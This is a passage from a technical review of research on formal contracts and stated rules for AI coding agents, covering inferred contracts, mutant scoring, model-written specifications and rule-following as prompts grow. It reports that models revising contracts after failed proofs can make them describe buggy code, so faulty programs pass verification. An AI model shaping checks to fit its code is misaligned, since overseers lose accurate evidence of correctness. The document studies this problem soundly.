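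This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. A null check stays valid through almost any rewrite because it constrains the code so little. The developers were also unusual, since many of them supported formal specification and several of the projects were verification tools. Even among them, the share of routines with contracts fell in three projects as the code grew. Estler and colleagues attribute this partly to large merges and partly to a mild "specification fatigue".

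Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, took 21 classes from Eiffel's standard library, which already had ordinary contracts, and strengthened the contracts without changing the code. One routine, `merge_right`, inserts a second list into the first at a cursor. Its original postcondition required only that the new length equal the sum of the two old lengths and that the cursor not move. Both conditions can hold even if the second list is inserted in the wrong place, which happened when the cursor was before the first element. Merging "un" into "fold" gave "funold" instead of "unfold". The stronger postcondition specifies the whole resulting sequence as everything up to the cursor, then the second list, then the rest of the first.

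They then ran the same random testing tool on both versions for the same number of hours. It found 48 real faults in the code with the original contracts and 103 with the strong ones. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 distinct faults. Eleven of the faults violated clauses that a tool had generated from short annotations, such as a list of what an operation may modify. Programmers rarely write such clauses by hand. The tests also exposed 15 errors in the original contracts, where experienced people had described the intended behaviour wrongly.

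The strong contracts took about one person-month to write and another week to correct through preliminary testing. The ratio of contract to code, counted in tokens, rose from 0.20 to 0.46. Polikarpova and colleagues cite 0.4 to 1.0 lines of tests per line of code as common in test-driven projects, and 1.5 to 9 units of specification per unit of code for correctness proofs. A bachelor's student who applied the method to nine C# classes needed 58 hours, including the time to learn it, and testing then found nine faults.

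These conditions are favourable because lists and sets have well-known mathematical descriptions, and the people who devised the method wrote the Eiffel contracts. A shop's refund policy, by contrast, has no standard definition to copy.

### Contracts inferred from running code

If nobody will write a contract, a tool can try to recover one from the program's behaviour. Daikon, the best-known tool of this kind, works in four steps:

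1. It adds instructions to the program that record the values of variables as it runs.
2. Somebody runs the program, usually on its tests.
3. Daikon fills a fixed set of patterns, such as "x ≤ y" or "x is constant", with the program's variables, and discards every candidate that a recorded value contradicts.
4. It reports the survivors as the likely contract.

Suppose someone runs Daikon on the shop's faulty `reserve_bulk`, which checks each lot separately. The tests start with 7 of 10 units reserved and request lots of 1 and 2, then a single lot of 4. Daikon keeps the candidate reserved ≤ total, along with candidates that hold only because of the chosen tests, such as total = 10. If another test requests lots of 2 and 2, the program reserves 11 units out of 10, and Daikon discards reserved ≤ total. The remaining candidates accurately describe the faulty program but omit the one rule the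 shop needed.

Any contract derived only from existing code has this problem, because the code is the only evidence of the intended behaviour. Such a contract can still help an agent that must preserve current behaviour, but it will preserve the bugs too. Prasetya and colleagues also note that Daikon finds only formulas that fit its patterns, and that a finite set of runs can't establish what happens in other runs.

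Misu, Lopes and colleagues (*Spec-Harness*, 2026) ran Daikon on two sets of Java methods. For an absolute-value function, a typical result was the true but nearly useless statement that if the input is one of three observed values, the output is one of three observed outputs.

They also ran Houdini, which starts from templates too but uses a verifier to discard candidates. Houdini's contracts passed the verifier for 94.2% of the methods in one set and 66.9% in the other, the highest rates of anything tested. But a verifier can't refute a precondition, because a precondition is an assumption, so Houdini kept all of them, including ones that contradicted each other. In 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, no valid input satisfied the precondition, so the proof succeeded without showing that the postcondition held for any valid input.

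### Scoring a contract with mutants

A complete contract rejects every wrong program, but nobody can test them all. The practical substitute is to test a sample of mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each, such as a `<` changed to `<=`. The verifier checks each mutant against the contract, and the contract's score is the share of mutants that fail.

Misu and colleagues work through an example. A Java method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it, here in plain notation:

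```
precondition:   'A' <= c <= 'z'
postcondition:  if 'a' <= c <= 'z', then 'A' <= result <= 'Z'
```

The verifier accepts this method, but a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also satisfy the contract. The contract also allows any result for capital letters. Its precondition excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which this method handles correctly.

A mutation tool made 33 mutants of the method. The model's contract caught 36% of them, while a contract with an exact postcondition for every branch caught 94%. An empty contract caught 9%.

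An empty contract catches nothing itself, but it still scores 0.09 because the verifier also runs its own safety checks. In a few mutants, the verifier could not prove that a value in the altered code stayed within range, and the score counts any failed verification as a catch. The highest possible score here is 0.94, because two of the mutants behave exactly like the original and no sound contract could reject them. The useful range for this method is therefore 0.09 to 0.94, and an author who doesn't know that may keep trying for a perfect score.

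Mutant scores rank contracts by completeness fairly well. On 55 contracts rated by two experienced Java programmers, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the programmers' ratings. Yet a postcondition rejected the mutant in only 27% of the catches. Timeouts produced 32%, and other failures in the altered code produced most of the rest.

A single number also gives no hint about what to repair. Removing the bad precondition from the letter-case contract fixes one of its two defects, but the score rises only from 0.36 to 0.39, and even that gain comes from another failed range check. Misu and colleagues therefore replace the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output, and ask the verifier to prove that the clause accepts the pair or that it rejects it. They ignore cases the verifier can't decide. This gives four scores:

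| Score | What the clause should do | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Accept the outputs of real runs | The postcondition is wrong or too strong |
| Postcondition completeness | Reject altered outputs | The postcondition is too weak |
| Precondition correctness | Accept valid inputs | The precondition is too strong |
| Precondition completeness | Reject inputs that make the method fail | The precondition is too weak |

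They applied these scores to nearly 15,000 contracts that had already passed the verifier. Most came from six language models, ranging from older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the verified contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in more than half of those cases the model had returned the method without annotations. Only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores.

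Newer agents did better when they could see the scores. Codex, running gpt-6.1-sol, wrote contracts that both passed the verifier and reached that threshold for 60% of 120 Java methods without the scores and 75% with them. On 120 other methods, many of them with loops, its rate rose from 25% to 41%. The rate for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52% to 62% on the first set and from 23% to 28% on the second, though the second gain could be chance. The final tests were separate from those the agents used for feedback. Stronger contracts were also harder to prove, and on the second set the share of Claude Code's contracts that passed the verifier fell from 68% to 45%.

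The scores do not cover frame conditions. They also depend on outputs from a reference implementation that Misu and colleagues assumed was correct. If a team computed the same scores from its own untested code, it would lead the agent to describe what that code does, including its faults.

### Models working from a description

A model that writes a contract from a description alone cannot copy bugs from the code, but it may misread the description or omit part of it. Prasetya and colleagues gave 24 models descriptions of 40 small programs, with a few example inputs and outputs but no code, and asked for full preconditions and postconditions as Python functions. They sent each request ten times. The results are from March 2026, but the strongest models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models.

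The commercial models got most tasks right and did better on preconditions than on postconditions. There was one postcondition that none of the 24 models got right. It was for a program that returns the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defines as a run of the same letter. The best attempts passed 93% of the tests but failed on strings such as "11", because they also counted repeated digits. Prasetya and colleagues remark that a human programmer might also miss this distinction.

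The handwritten tests exercised every branch of each program, yet 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed them turned out to be wrong when the researchers added tool-generated tests.

Richter and Wehrheim found a much bigger gap between tests and verification. They asked GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5 to write contracts for 164 Python problems. They checked each contract against a correct reference program, first with the problem's tests and then with CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a contract. They counted a contract as sound if CrossHair found no such input within 60 seconds, which doesn't prove that none exists.

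| What the model had to write | Correct on the tests | Sound under the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A postcondition only | 59.1–86.6% | 11.5–13.4% |
| A precondition and a postcondition | 73.6–89.0% | 66.7–81.1% |

One problem asks for the largest prime factor of n, assuming n is greater than 1 and not prime. A model asked to write only a postcondition required the result to be a prime that divides n. No precondition excluded n = 1, so CrossHair tried it and reported a bug in a correct program. The postcondition was also too weak, since it accepted any prime factor, not just the largest.

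The drop to around 12% is partly due to the request, which didn't ask those models for a precondition. Between 75.8% and 82.0% of the postcondition-only contracts failed because they let in invalid inputs. Most of the postconditions held when given the correct precondition, though those written together with a precondition still did about ten points better. Anyone who plans to run a verifier should therefore ask for both a precondition and a postcondition. Even when models were asked for both, only 12.9% to 29.9% of the contracts were both sound and strong enough for CrossHair to catch every mutant.

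Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a comparable single-attempt rate with *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 tasks in the proof language Lean. OpenAI's o3 wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the tasks.

### Models that can see the code

Contracts written with the code in view are easier to prove. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed the contracts and proof hints from 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, but kept the code, comments and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel to write the missing annotations, using the verifier's error messages to revise them. Within eight rounds of repair, they had produced annotations that verified for 98.2% of the programs.

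Those programs were correct, but an agent's code may not be, and the purpose of a contract is to find out. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this case in October 2026 in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They collected 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning switched off, wrote contracts for the programs, and a verifier checked each program against its contract.

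On the correct programs, the models' contracts verified most often (22.7% of the time) when they were written from the code alone, compared with 18.5% when the model also had the problem statement. One program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure and returns 2n(n−1)+1. With only the code, GPT-5.5 copied that formula into the postcondition, so the proof was immediate. When it also had the problem statement, it defined the figure step by step as the statement did, and the verifier couldn't prove that this definition matched the formula. The second contract is still the better check on the code, because the first would have verified just as easily if the formula had been wrong.

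On the faulty programs, the models had both the requirement and the code, and nobody told them that the code was wrong. A faithful contract should make verification fail. Across the three models, the 2,709 contracts came out like this:

| Outcome on faulty code | Share |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the requirement, and the program fails | 25% |
| The program fails, but the contract is wrong too | 14% |
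| The program passes because the contract follows the faulty code | 4% |
| The program passes because the contract is too weak | 3% |
| The program fails, but the contract resists classification | 18% |
| The contract is not valid in the specification language | 36% |

Only about 7% of the contracts accepted faulty code as correct. These are dangerous because every other failure at least prompts someone to look. For GPT-5.5, 27 of these contracts described the buggy behaviour, while 6 were merely too weak to rule it out. An author who looks only for missing clauses would miss most of them, since the contracts that describe the bug are specific and detailed.

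The classification is rough. Wang and colleagues ran up to 40 contest tests per contract and sorted the results by thresholds, and the resulting classifications agreed only moderately with human judgment. Models that reason before answering might also do better.

Repair rounds helped only modestly. Feedback from the verifier, together with a model that judged when to stop, raised success from 18.5% to 24.3% on correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% on faulty ones. But on the faulty programs, GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse. When a proof fails, either the contract or the code may be at fault, and a model that keeps revising the contract can end up making it match the bug.

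This suggests writing the contract for an agent's work from the requirement before the code exists, or at least having a model draft the preconditions and postconditions without seeing the implementation. The model can then read the code to write loop invariants and other proof hints, which depend on it. There is little evidence that this split helps. Wang and colleagues tried a version in which the model first reasoned from the requirement alone, but without the repair rounds, this step made almost no difference on faulty code.

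### Checking a draft

The cheapest check is a handful of examples, some of which the contract should accept and some of which it should reject. Here is a draft postcondition for `reserve_bulk`, where `before` and `after` are the reserved units before and after the call:

```
def post(total, before, lots, result, after):
    if result:
        return after == before + sum(lots) and after <= total
    return after == before
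```

With 10 units in total and 7 reserved before the call, five examples are enough to find a hole:

| Lots | Result | Reserved after | Should it pass? | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | True | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | False | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | True | 11 | No | No |
| 2 and 2 | False | 9 | No | No |
| 1 and 2 | False | 7 | No | Yes |

In the last row, the shop refuses a request that fits, and the draft allows the refusal. To rule this out, the last line of the function also needs `sum(lots) > total - before`. Writing the examples also reveals that the draft takes only one value for `total`, so it cannot detect an edit that raises the total during the call.

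Examples that a contract should reject matter most, because a vacuous contract passes all the others. Ye and colleagues made these by altering each correct example in at least three ways, unless its output was just true or false, and labelled each altered example by whether it broke the precondition or the postcondition. The precondition also needs its own examples of valid inputs. Without them, a contract like Houdini's, which rejects every input, will pass.

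Existing tests can help reveal when a contract is too weak. In Faria and colleagues' setup, the verifier checks the tests' assertions using only the contract, not the code. For example, a search function might be meant to return −1 when a value is missing, while its postcondition requires only that any valid position returned must hold the value. The postcondition leaves the result open when there is no match, so the verifier can't prove the assertion that the result is −1. Running the test on correct code would not reveal this gap, because the test would pass.

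Mutants reveal gaps that the author did not think to write an example for. Each surviving mutant either behaves exactly like the original or shows something the contract leaves open. It is worth scoring the empty contract first to see how many mutants fail for reasons unrelated to the clauses.

None of this helps if the author has misunderstood the requirement, because the examples will contain the same misunderstanding. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that tries to catch such errors in translation. One model translates the formal clause back into English, and another compares the result with the original sentence, clause by clause in both directions. For a method that inserts an element into a list, this comparison exposed a draft that required the position to be less than the list's size, which rules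 out adding an element at the end.

Monty also runs the code on generated inputs, but without assuming that the code satisfies the right reading. It keeps the most plausible reading that the code satisfies and the most plausible one that the code violates. If both are still candidates, it finds a case where they differ and asks the programmer what should happen. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the whole procedure raised the share of returned translations that were correct by about 17 percentage points on one dataset, to 91.6%, and by 21 points on a second, to 85%. The "programmer" in those experiments was a program that already had the right answer, so real authors may gain less.

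A second person can do the same job, and Ye and colleagues had at least two authors review every task in their benchmark. The reviewer should start from the requirement rather than the code, since the code can mislead a person as it misled the models. A specific case is also easier to judge than a formula. The shop's manager can answer "If someone asks for two lots of 2 and only 3 units are free, should we reserve one lot or none?" without knowing what a postcondition is.

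## Whether models follow contracts stated in the prompt

Suppose the shop's owner pastes the contract for `reserve_bulk` into the prompt, and nothing checks the result. An experimenter could test whether the text alone makes a difference by giving models the same tasks in three versions: the goal alone, the goal with its invariants in plain English, and the goal with the same invariants as formulas or executable checks. The experimenter would then use hidden tests to measure how often the code from each version breaks an invariant.

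No published experiment seems to state an invariant over lasting data, such as reserved ≤ total, in the prompt and count how often new code breaks it. Existing experiments cover parts of the question, namely the form of a requirement, rules about inputs, and rules about the structure of code. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, points out that popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench mainly test implementation and not whether a model understands a specification. It calls for benchmarks that compare natural-language and formal specifications directly.

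Newcomb (2025), in *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints*, comes closest to comparing prompts that state a goal with prompts that state a contract. Six models wrote whole classes in Python, Java and C++. Adding explicit preconditions and postconditions to the prompt made their first attempts more accurate, most clearly in Python, and models that were smaller or had started out weaker improved the most. Postconditions also add information about what the code should do, so the contract form itself may account for little of the improvement. That information is still a reason to include them in a prompt.

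### The same requirement in prose and in logic

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with an English description and a formal contract that experts had checked. The contracts are in the notation of Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. Ten models wrote Rust code from the description alone, from the contract alone, or from both. They had one attempt and no feedback, and nobody asked them for proofs. These are the shares of problems that five of the models solved:

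| Model | Description only | Contract only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 43.9% | 51.6% |

All ten models did best with the description alone and worst with the contract alone. Adding a correct contract to the description lowered their scores by between 4 and 31 points.

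One common cause of failure is that the models copied Verus's proof-only number types into executable code, where they are syntax errors. A coding agent would see the compiler error and fix it on the next pass, so some of these failures would probably disappear in practice. Xie and colleagues also suspect the training data, which contains many programming problems with solutions but few formal contracts with matching code.

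The contracts in this benchmark probably add no requirements to the descriptions. The researchers wrote 91 contracts by hand and had a coding agent draft the rest from the descriptions, and experts checked that each one accepted all correct solutions and no others. The result is therefore evidence against translating a clear requirement into formal notation just to help a model write the code. But the shop needs to add a clause that the request omitted, and the result provides little evidence about whether that helps.

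For simpler rules, notation seems to make no difference. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 12 programming tasks with six rules each, such as which language to use or which libraries to avoid. The rules appeared as full sentences, short phrases or terse bracketed tags. Across 247 runs, the models followed 97.0% of the rules written as full sentences, 96.3% of those written as short phrases and 97.2% of those written as tags. These differences are well within what chance would produce.

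The content of a rule mattered far more. Before the experiment, Tang had marked two of the six rules in each task as going against the way models usually write code. Models violated the marked rules in 46 of 494 checks and the other rules in 1 of 988. Most of the failures came from two web-page tasks. In one, the models were told to put the styling in CSS Modules, which are separate style files, but they wrote it into the page code in 17 of 21 runs. In the other, they broke an explicit ban on styling in the page code in 19 of 21 runs.

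In a follow-up, Tang banned Python's `urllib` library. The model avoided it for network requests but used its address parser in all nine runs.

A few of the failures were the author's fault, because in five runs the model had to both use CSS Modules, which need a second file, and deliver everything in one file.

Tang did not test the models without the rules, so the 97% doesn't measure the rules' effect. Models may follow an ordinary rule because they would have written the code that way anyway. A rule only makes a difference when the model would otherwise do something else, and the failures occurred in those cases.

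### Contracts that a model writes for itself

If writing contracts is too much work for people, a model could write the contract first and then code from it. Gidey, Yang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with five open models on 1,007 competitive-programming tasks (*Better Specifications, Better Code*). Each contract described the program's interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants, with every clause written both as an expression and in English.

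The original model always wrote the final code, and it always saw the task description. Only the contract varied. In the baseline there was none. Next, the same model wrote a contract before coding. In the third version, the contract came from a copy of the model fine-tuned on 2,056 pairs of tasks and contracts. In the last, that copy also checked its contract against the task and tried to repair it, up to five times. The numbers are tasks solved, out of 1,007, with one program per task:

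| Model | No contract | Model's own contract | Fine-tuned model's contract | Repaired contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

Every model improved at every step, but only slightly. An unaided contract added between one and ten tasks, and the whole procedure added 15 to 33, or 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-27B, repair turned 22 failures into passes but also 16 passes into failures, a difference that could easily be chance. The main evidence for a real effect is that all five models improved.

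The contracts can't have added any requirements, since the models derived them from the same task description. They could still help by making the models work out what the task means before they start coding. An ordinary plan of similar length might do that just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

Gidey and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B each part of the repaired contract alone. The model solved 211 tasks with postconditions, 208 with preconditions and 204 with invariants, compared with 198 with no contract and 213 with the whole contract. These differences are too small to rank the parts with any confidence. The tasks are also poor tests of invariants, because each program reads an input, prints an answer and ends, with no stock records that later operations must keep consistent.

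The better evidence that models act on a contract comes from cases where the contract was wrong. One task required a calculation over every contiguous segment of a sequence. The contract described this correctly in English, but the accompanying expression did the calculation only once, and so did the code written from it. Two of the researchers judged the final contracts by hand and found only 176 to 426 of 1,007 correct, depending on the model. Programs written from correct contracts passed 25% to 36% of the time, compared with less than 19% for every category of defective contract. Gidey and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, since an easy task is easier both to specify and to solve.

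The automatic check did little to help find the bad contracts. For Qwen3.5-27B, it flagged 507 contracts, of which 296 needed repair, and it missed another 185 that did.

These models solved at most about a fifth of the tasks, so the results may not apply to much stronger models. Limited evidence suggests that stronger models gain less. The strongest model in the experiment solved only one more task when it wrote its own contract, and Newcomb also found that strong models benefited least.

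Whether a structured specification helps a model can also depend on whether the model has been trained to use one. In *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, Guo and Huang (2026) had a model with 3 billion parameters write small quantum-computing programs, with and without a list of structural decisions about the program in the prompt. After training on such lists, the model matched the intended structure 32 points more often with the list than without it. Without that training, the list reduced matches by 13 points. They could not confirm any gain on the 20 tasks that appeared in no training data. They call the list a contract but say it isn't one in Meyer's sense, since it has no preconditions or postconditions.

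### Preconditions and the inputs that break them

Most coding benchmarks never test code on invalid inputs. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python problems whose reference solutions start with assertions about the input, for example that a radius is positive. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced HumanEval+, describes these assertions as a way to filter invalid inputs out of the tests. It also suggests that they could be added to the prompt to clarify the problem description.

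Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?* They reversed the filter, so their test suite, PACT, runs programs on the inputs that the assertions forbid.

Finding such inputs takes some care. A function with n clauses has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of clauses to break, and a model asked for an input that breaks one clause often breaks another by accident. PACT therefore uses an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values that make a set of logical formulas true. It works in three steps:

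1. A language model, o4-mini, translates the clauses into the solver's language.
2. For each combination, PACT negates the clauses it wants to break and leaves the others as they are.
3. The solver returns an input that fits, or shows that none exists, in which case PACT drops the combination.

One function takes two binary strings of equal length. Its clauses are that both inputs are strings (C0), that their lengths are equal (C1), and that they contain only the digits 0 and 1 (C2). To test the length rule alone, PACT asks for an input satisfying

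C0 ∧ ¬C1 ∧ C2

The pair "01" and "1" would work. No input can violate C0 while satisfying C2, because only a string can be a binary string, so that combination is excluded.

Lim and colleagues scored each input by comparing the clauses it was meant to break with the ones it broke. The score is the number of clauses in both sets divided by the number in either. On HumanEval+, the solver's inputs averaged 86%, compared with 76% for inputs that o4-mini wrote directly.

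They then compared two prompts. One worked the clauses into the English description. The other added one forbidden call for each clause, along with the error it should produce. Four small open models of 2025, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, wrote the code. The table gives the results on HumanEval+, where pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt, judged on valid inputs:

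| Model | Clauses enforced, prose only | Clauses enforced, with examples | pass@1, prose only | pass@1, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3 | 25% | 91% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 44% | 79% | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 | 28% | 88% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 53% | 70% | 72.2% | 67.1% |

When the prompt described the contract only in prose, the code caught violations of 25–53% of the clauses. Adding one example per clause raised this to 70–91%. The gain was smaller on MBPP+, where examples raised the range from 58–71% to 75–96%.

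Lim and colleagues count a precondition as respected only if the function checks it and rejects bad input. Under Meyer's division of duties, however, the caller must ensure that the precondition holds, and the function should not check it. A prompt saying that an input "must be a non-empty string" doesn't specify which convention applies, so the results don't show that the models ignored half or more of their contracts. An example that ends in an error message shows that the function should do the check, and much of the jump from 25% to 91% may come from removing that ambiguity.

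Some of the missing checks would also have made little practical difference. For example, one function removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Working from prose, the DeepSeek model checked that the string was not empty and that the character had length one, but not that either was a string. When shown calls such as `remove_Occ(2.0, 3.0)`, it added the type checks. But Python already raises an error when code takes the length of a number, so the earlier version would have stopped on that call too.

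The paper also doesn't say whether the tests excluded the examples in the prompt, so some tests may have repeated calls the models had already been shown. Every prompt included the contract in some form, so the results don't show how many violations the models would have caught if given only the goal.

Lim and colleagues see a trade-off between enforcing contracts and getting the main function right, because adding the examples lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+ by 1 to 5 points. They illustrate it with a function that should square every third number in a list and cube every fourth, with squaring taking priority. The version written with examples had good input checks but left the numbers at positions 0 and 12 unchanged. The support for a general trade-off is thin, however, because a drop of 1 to 5 points is only two to eight of the 164 problems, and two of the four models scored slightly higher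 on MBPP+ with the examples.

The practical advice is better supported. The prompt can also include the examples that an author writes to check a draft contract, such as the request for lots of 2 and 2 that the shop must refuse.

### When structural requirements pile up

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, tested agents that built whole web services from an empty folder. Every agent had to implement the same interface, with 19 operations on articles, comments, users, profiles and tags. The same suite of 291 checks judged every result by sending requests to the running server. What varied was the set of structural requirements:

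| Level | What the prompt requires besides the interface | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A named web framework | 8 |
| 1 | The framework, plus either a four-layer architecture or a named database | 24 |
| 2 | The framework and a database, plus either the architecture or a named database library | 32 |
| 3 | All of these | 16 |

The 80 tasks cover eight frameworks. Separate tools checked the source code for each structural requirement, and a program that violated any of them scored zero.

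Of the ten pairings of an agent program with a model that completed the main comparison, eight passed more than half the checks at level 0. By level 3, these eight had lost between 14 and 45 points, with an average loss of 30. Three of the models were tested on only a 16-task subset to save money. Scores did not always fall steadily. GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 27% by level 2 and then recovered to 48% at level 3, while MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better at level 1 than at level 0 with both agent programs.

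The agents generally followed the structural rules, but the code they wrote often didn't work. Dente and colleagues classified the failed runs of two models, and broken structural rules accounted for 1% of them for Qwen3-Coder-Next and none for MiniMax-M2.5. Removing the zero scores for broken rules only reduces the average loss from 30 points to 28. These results don't fit the idea that models forget the rules, although the name "constraint decay" suggests that they lose track of the rules or the task as rules accumulate.

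The rules may still have caused the loss by making the task bigger. At level 0, nothing stops an agent from keeping all its data in memory. Once the prompt names a database, the agent has to connect to it, create the tables and write correct queries, and each of those steps can go wrong. A person would find that version harder too. To separate the requirements, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in exactly one:

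| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 points |
| SQLAlchemy library | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize library | −0.6 points |

The last two rows are the most informative. Requiring a database library adds a rule to a task that already needs a database, and it barely changed the score (the standard errors are about 2 points). If the number of rules were what mattered, scores should have fallen here too. The architecture requirement is the best evidence that the number of rules does matter, because it lowered the score by 9 points without adding any behaviour for the tests to check. But it also adds work, since the agent has to spread the program over four directories and connect the parts correctly.

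The types of error also suggest that much of the difficulty lies in databases. Wrong queries and database crashes made up 47% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors. Another 23% came from mishandled logins, which have no obvious connection to the structural rules. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because one framework, Fastify, rejects certain empty requests.

A cleaner test would compare agents told to use a database with agents that chose one themselves, or would include the database in the stated goal. Until someone runs such a test, the 30-point drop is best read as the effect of a harder assignment, with the rules themselves accounting for a modest and uncertain part of it.

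A structural rule can even help a model write code that works. *Can we force LLMs to generate the code we really want?*, a research blog post, reports on prompts that required the Singleton pattern, which allows a program only one object of a given class. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction every time, and the share of functional tests it passed rose by 34 points. The post also stresses that the best way to prompt varies greatly between models.

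### Many rules at once

A full contract for a repository could easily run to dozens of clauses. The most detailed measurements of what happens as instructions accumulate come from Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. It covers 15 models, 36 kinds of rule and prompts with between 1 and 12 rules. A program checked every answer, so no model had to act as judge. The average share of rules kept, in a prompt with k rules, closely follows

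72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Vasileva fitted a formula to results from prompts with up to eight rules. In this formula, a single rule has a 72% chance of success, and each further rule multiplies the average success rate by 0.922. The formula then predicted the results for prompts with nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 points on average.

This is the rate for each rule. The chance of keeping all the rules at once falls much faster, and Vasileva fitted a separate curve to it, e^(−0.376k) + 0.003:

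| Rules in the prompt | Average share of rules kept | Chance of keeping all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% |
| 5 | 52% | 16% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

With one rule the two columns should agree, and the small gap between them is an error in the fits. The last column can't be calculated by raising the average rate to the power of the number of rules. At eight rules the average is 41%, which would give less than 0.1%, but the models kept all eight rules 5.7% of the time. This is because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones, and the complete successes come mostly from the strong models and the easy rules.

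None of these were coding tasks. A typical prompt asked for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, using only words of up to eight letters and avoiding the letter "e", a rule that few contract clauses resemble. As more rules were added, compliance fell most for rules that require keeping count throughout the text, and hardly changed for a rule to include a particular word.

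A rough comparison with Tang's coding experiment shows that the formula's numbers don't transfer to ordinary engineering rules. The formula predicts that models given six rules will keep 48% of them, but the models Tang tested kept about 97%. The 47 failures fell in at most 47 of the 247 runs, so at least 81% of the programs kept all six rules.

The formula's factor of 0.922 also averages over very different models, whose individual factors range from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus. GPT-5.5 followed all its rules more than half the time until it had seven, while 12 of the 15 models dropped below half at three or fewer. Some of the decline came from short output limits. DeepSeek's factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877 when it had more room to answer.

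*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested 27 combinations of instructions on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, though the instructions concerned output format, the model's persona and the urgency of the request. The scores of GPT-4.1 and its smaller version varied by less than 7 points. The older GPT-4o ranged from 75% to 88%, and its smaller version from 70% to 85%. Some instructions did not lower scores on their own, but the effect of combining instructions was not simply the sum of their separate effects.

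The compounding of small failure rates does carry over to contracts. Vasileva found that failures on different rules in the same answer were nearly independent, so choosing rules that "go well together" doesn't help. If a model follows each clause 97% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows all of six clauses 83% of the time and all of twenty only 54%. This calculation assumes that adding clauses doesn't make each one harder to follow, and it covers a single response, before any forgetting over a long session.

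Asking a model to plan first did not reliably raise the number of rules it could handle. Having it check and correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by at most one or two. Five attempts helped much less than they would have if failures were independent, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts each time. An agent that has broken a clause may therefore break it again on the next try unless it is told what went wrong.

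## Whether stated rules last through long sessions and in instruction files

Suppose the shop's owner states the rule reserved ≤ total at the start of a session, and the agent then works for three hours. By the time it writes a refund function, the rule is far back in the session, behind source files, test output and the agent's own messages. The agent can keep track of its goal more easily, because a failing test or a missing feature turns up again on each pass of the loop. Nothing similar reminds it of the invariant, which any single edit can break. Tang found 97% compliance with ordinary engineering rules, but on small, separate tasks, so that rate may not hold in long sessions.

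Developers can state a standing rule in the conversation or write it in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The file saves them from repeating the rule, but it can go out of date.

### Prohibitions and requirements over time

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well 12 models follow rules as a session gets longer, using 4,416 trials. The model plays an assistant that investigates why a web application lost its connection to a cache. On its second turn it reads a policy file with eight rules. Three require every reply to include an opening "STATUS:", a closing tag and an incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After a few scripted requests, the user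 only tells the model to carry on. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asks for a full report on the incident, and a program checks it against all eight rules.

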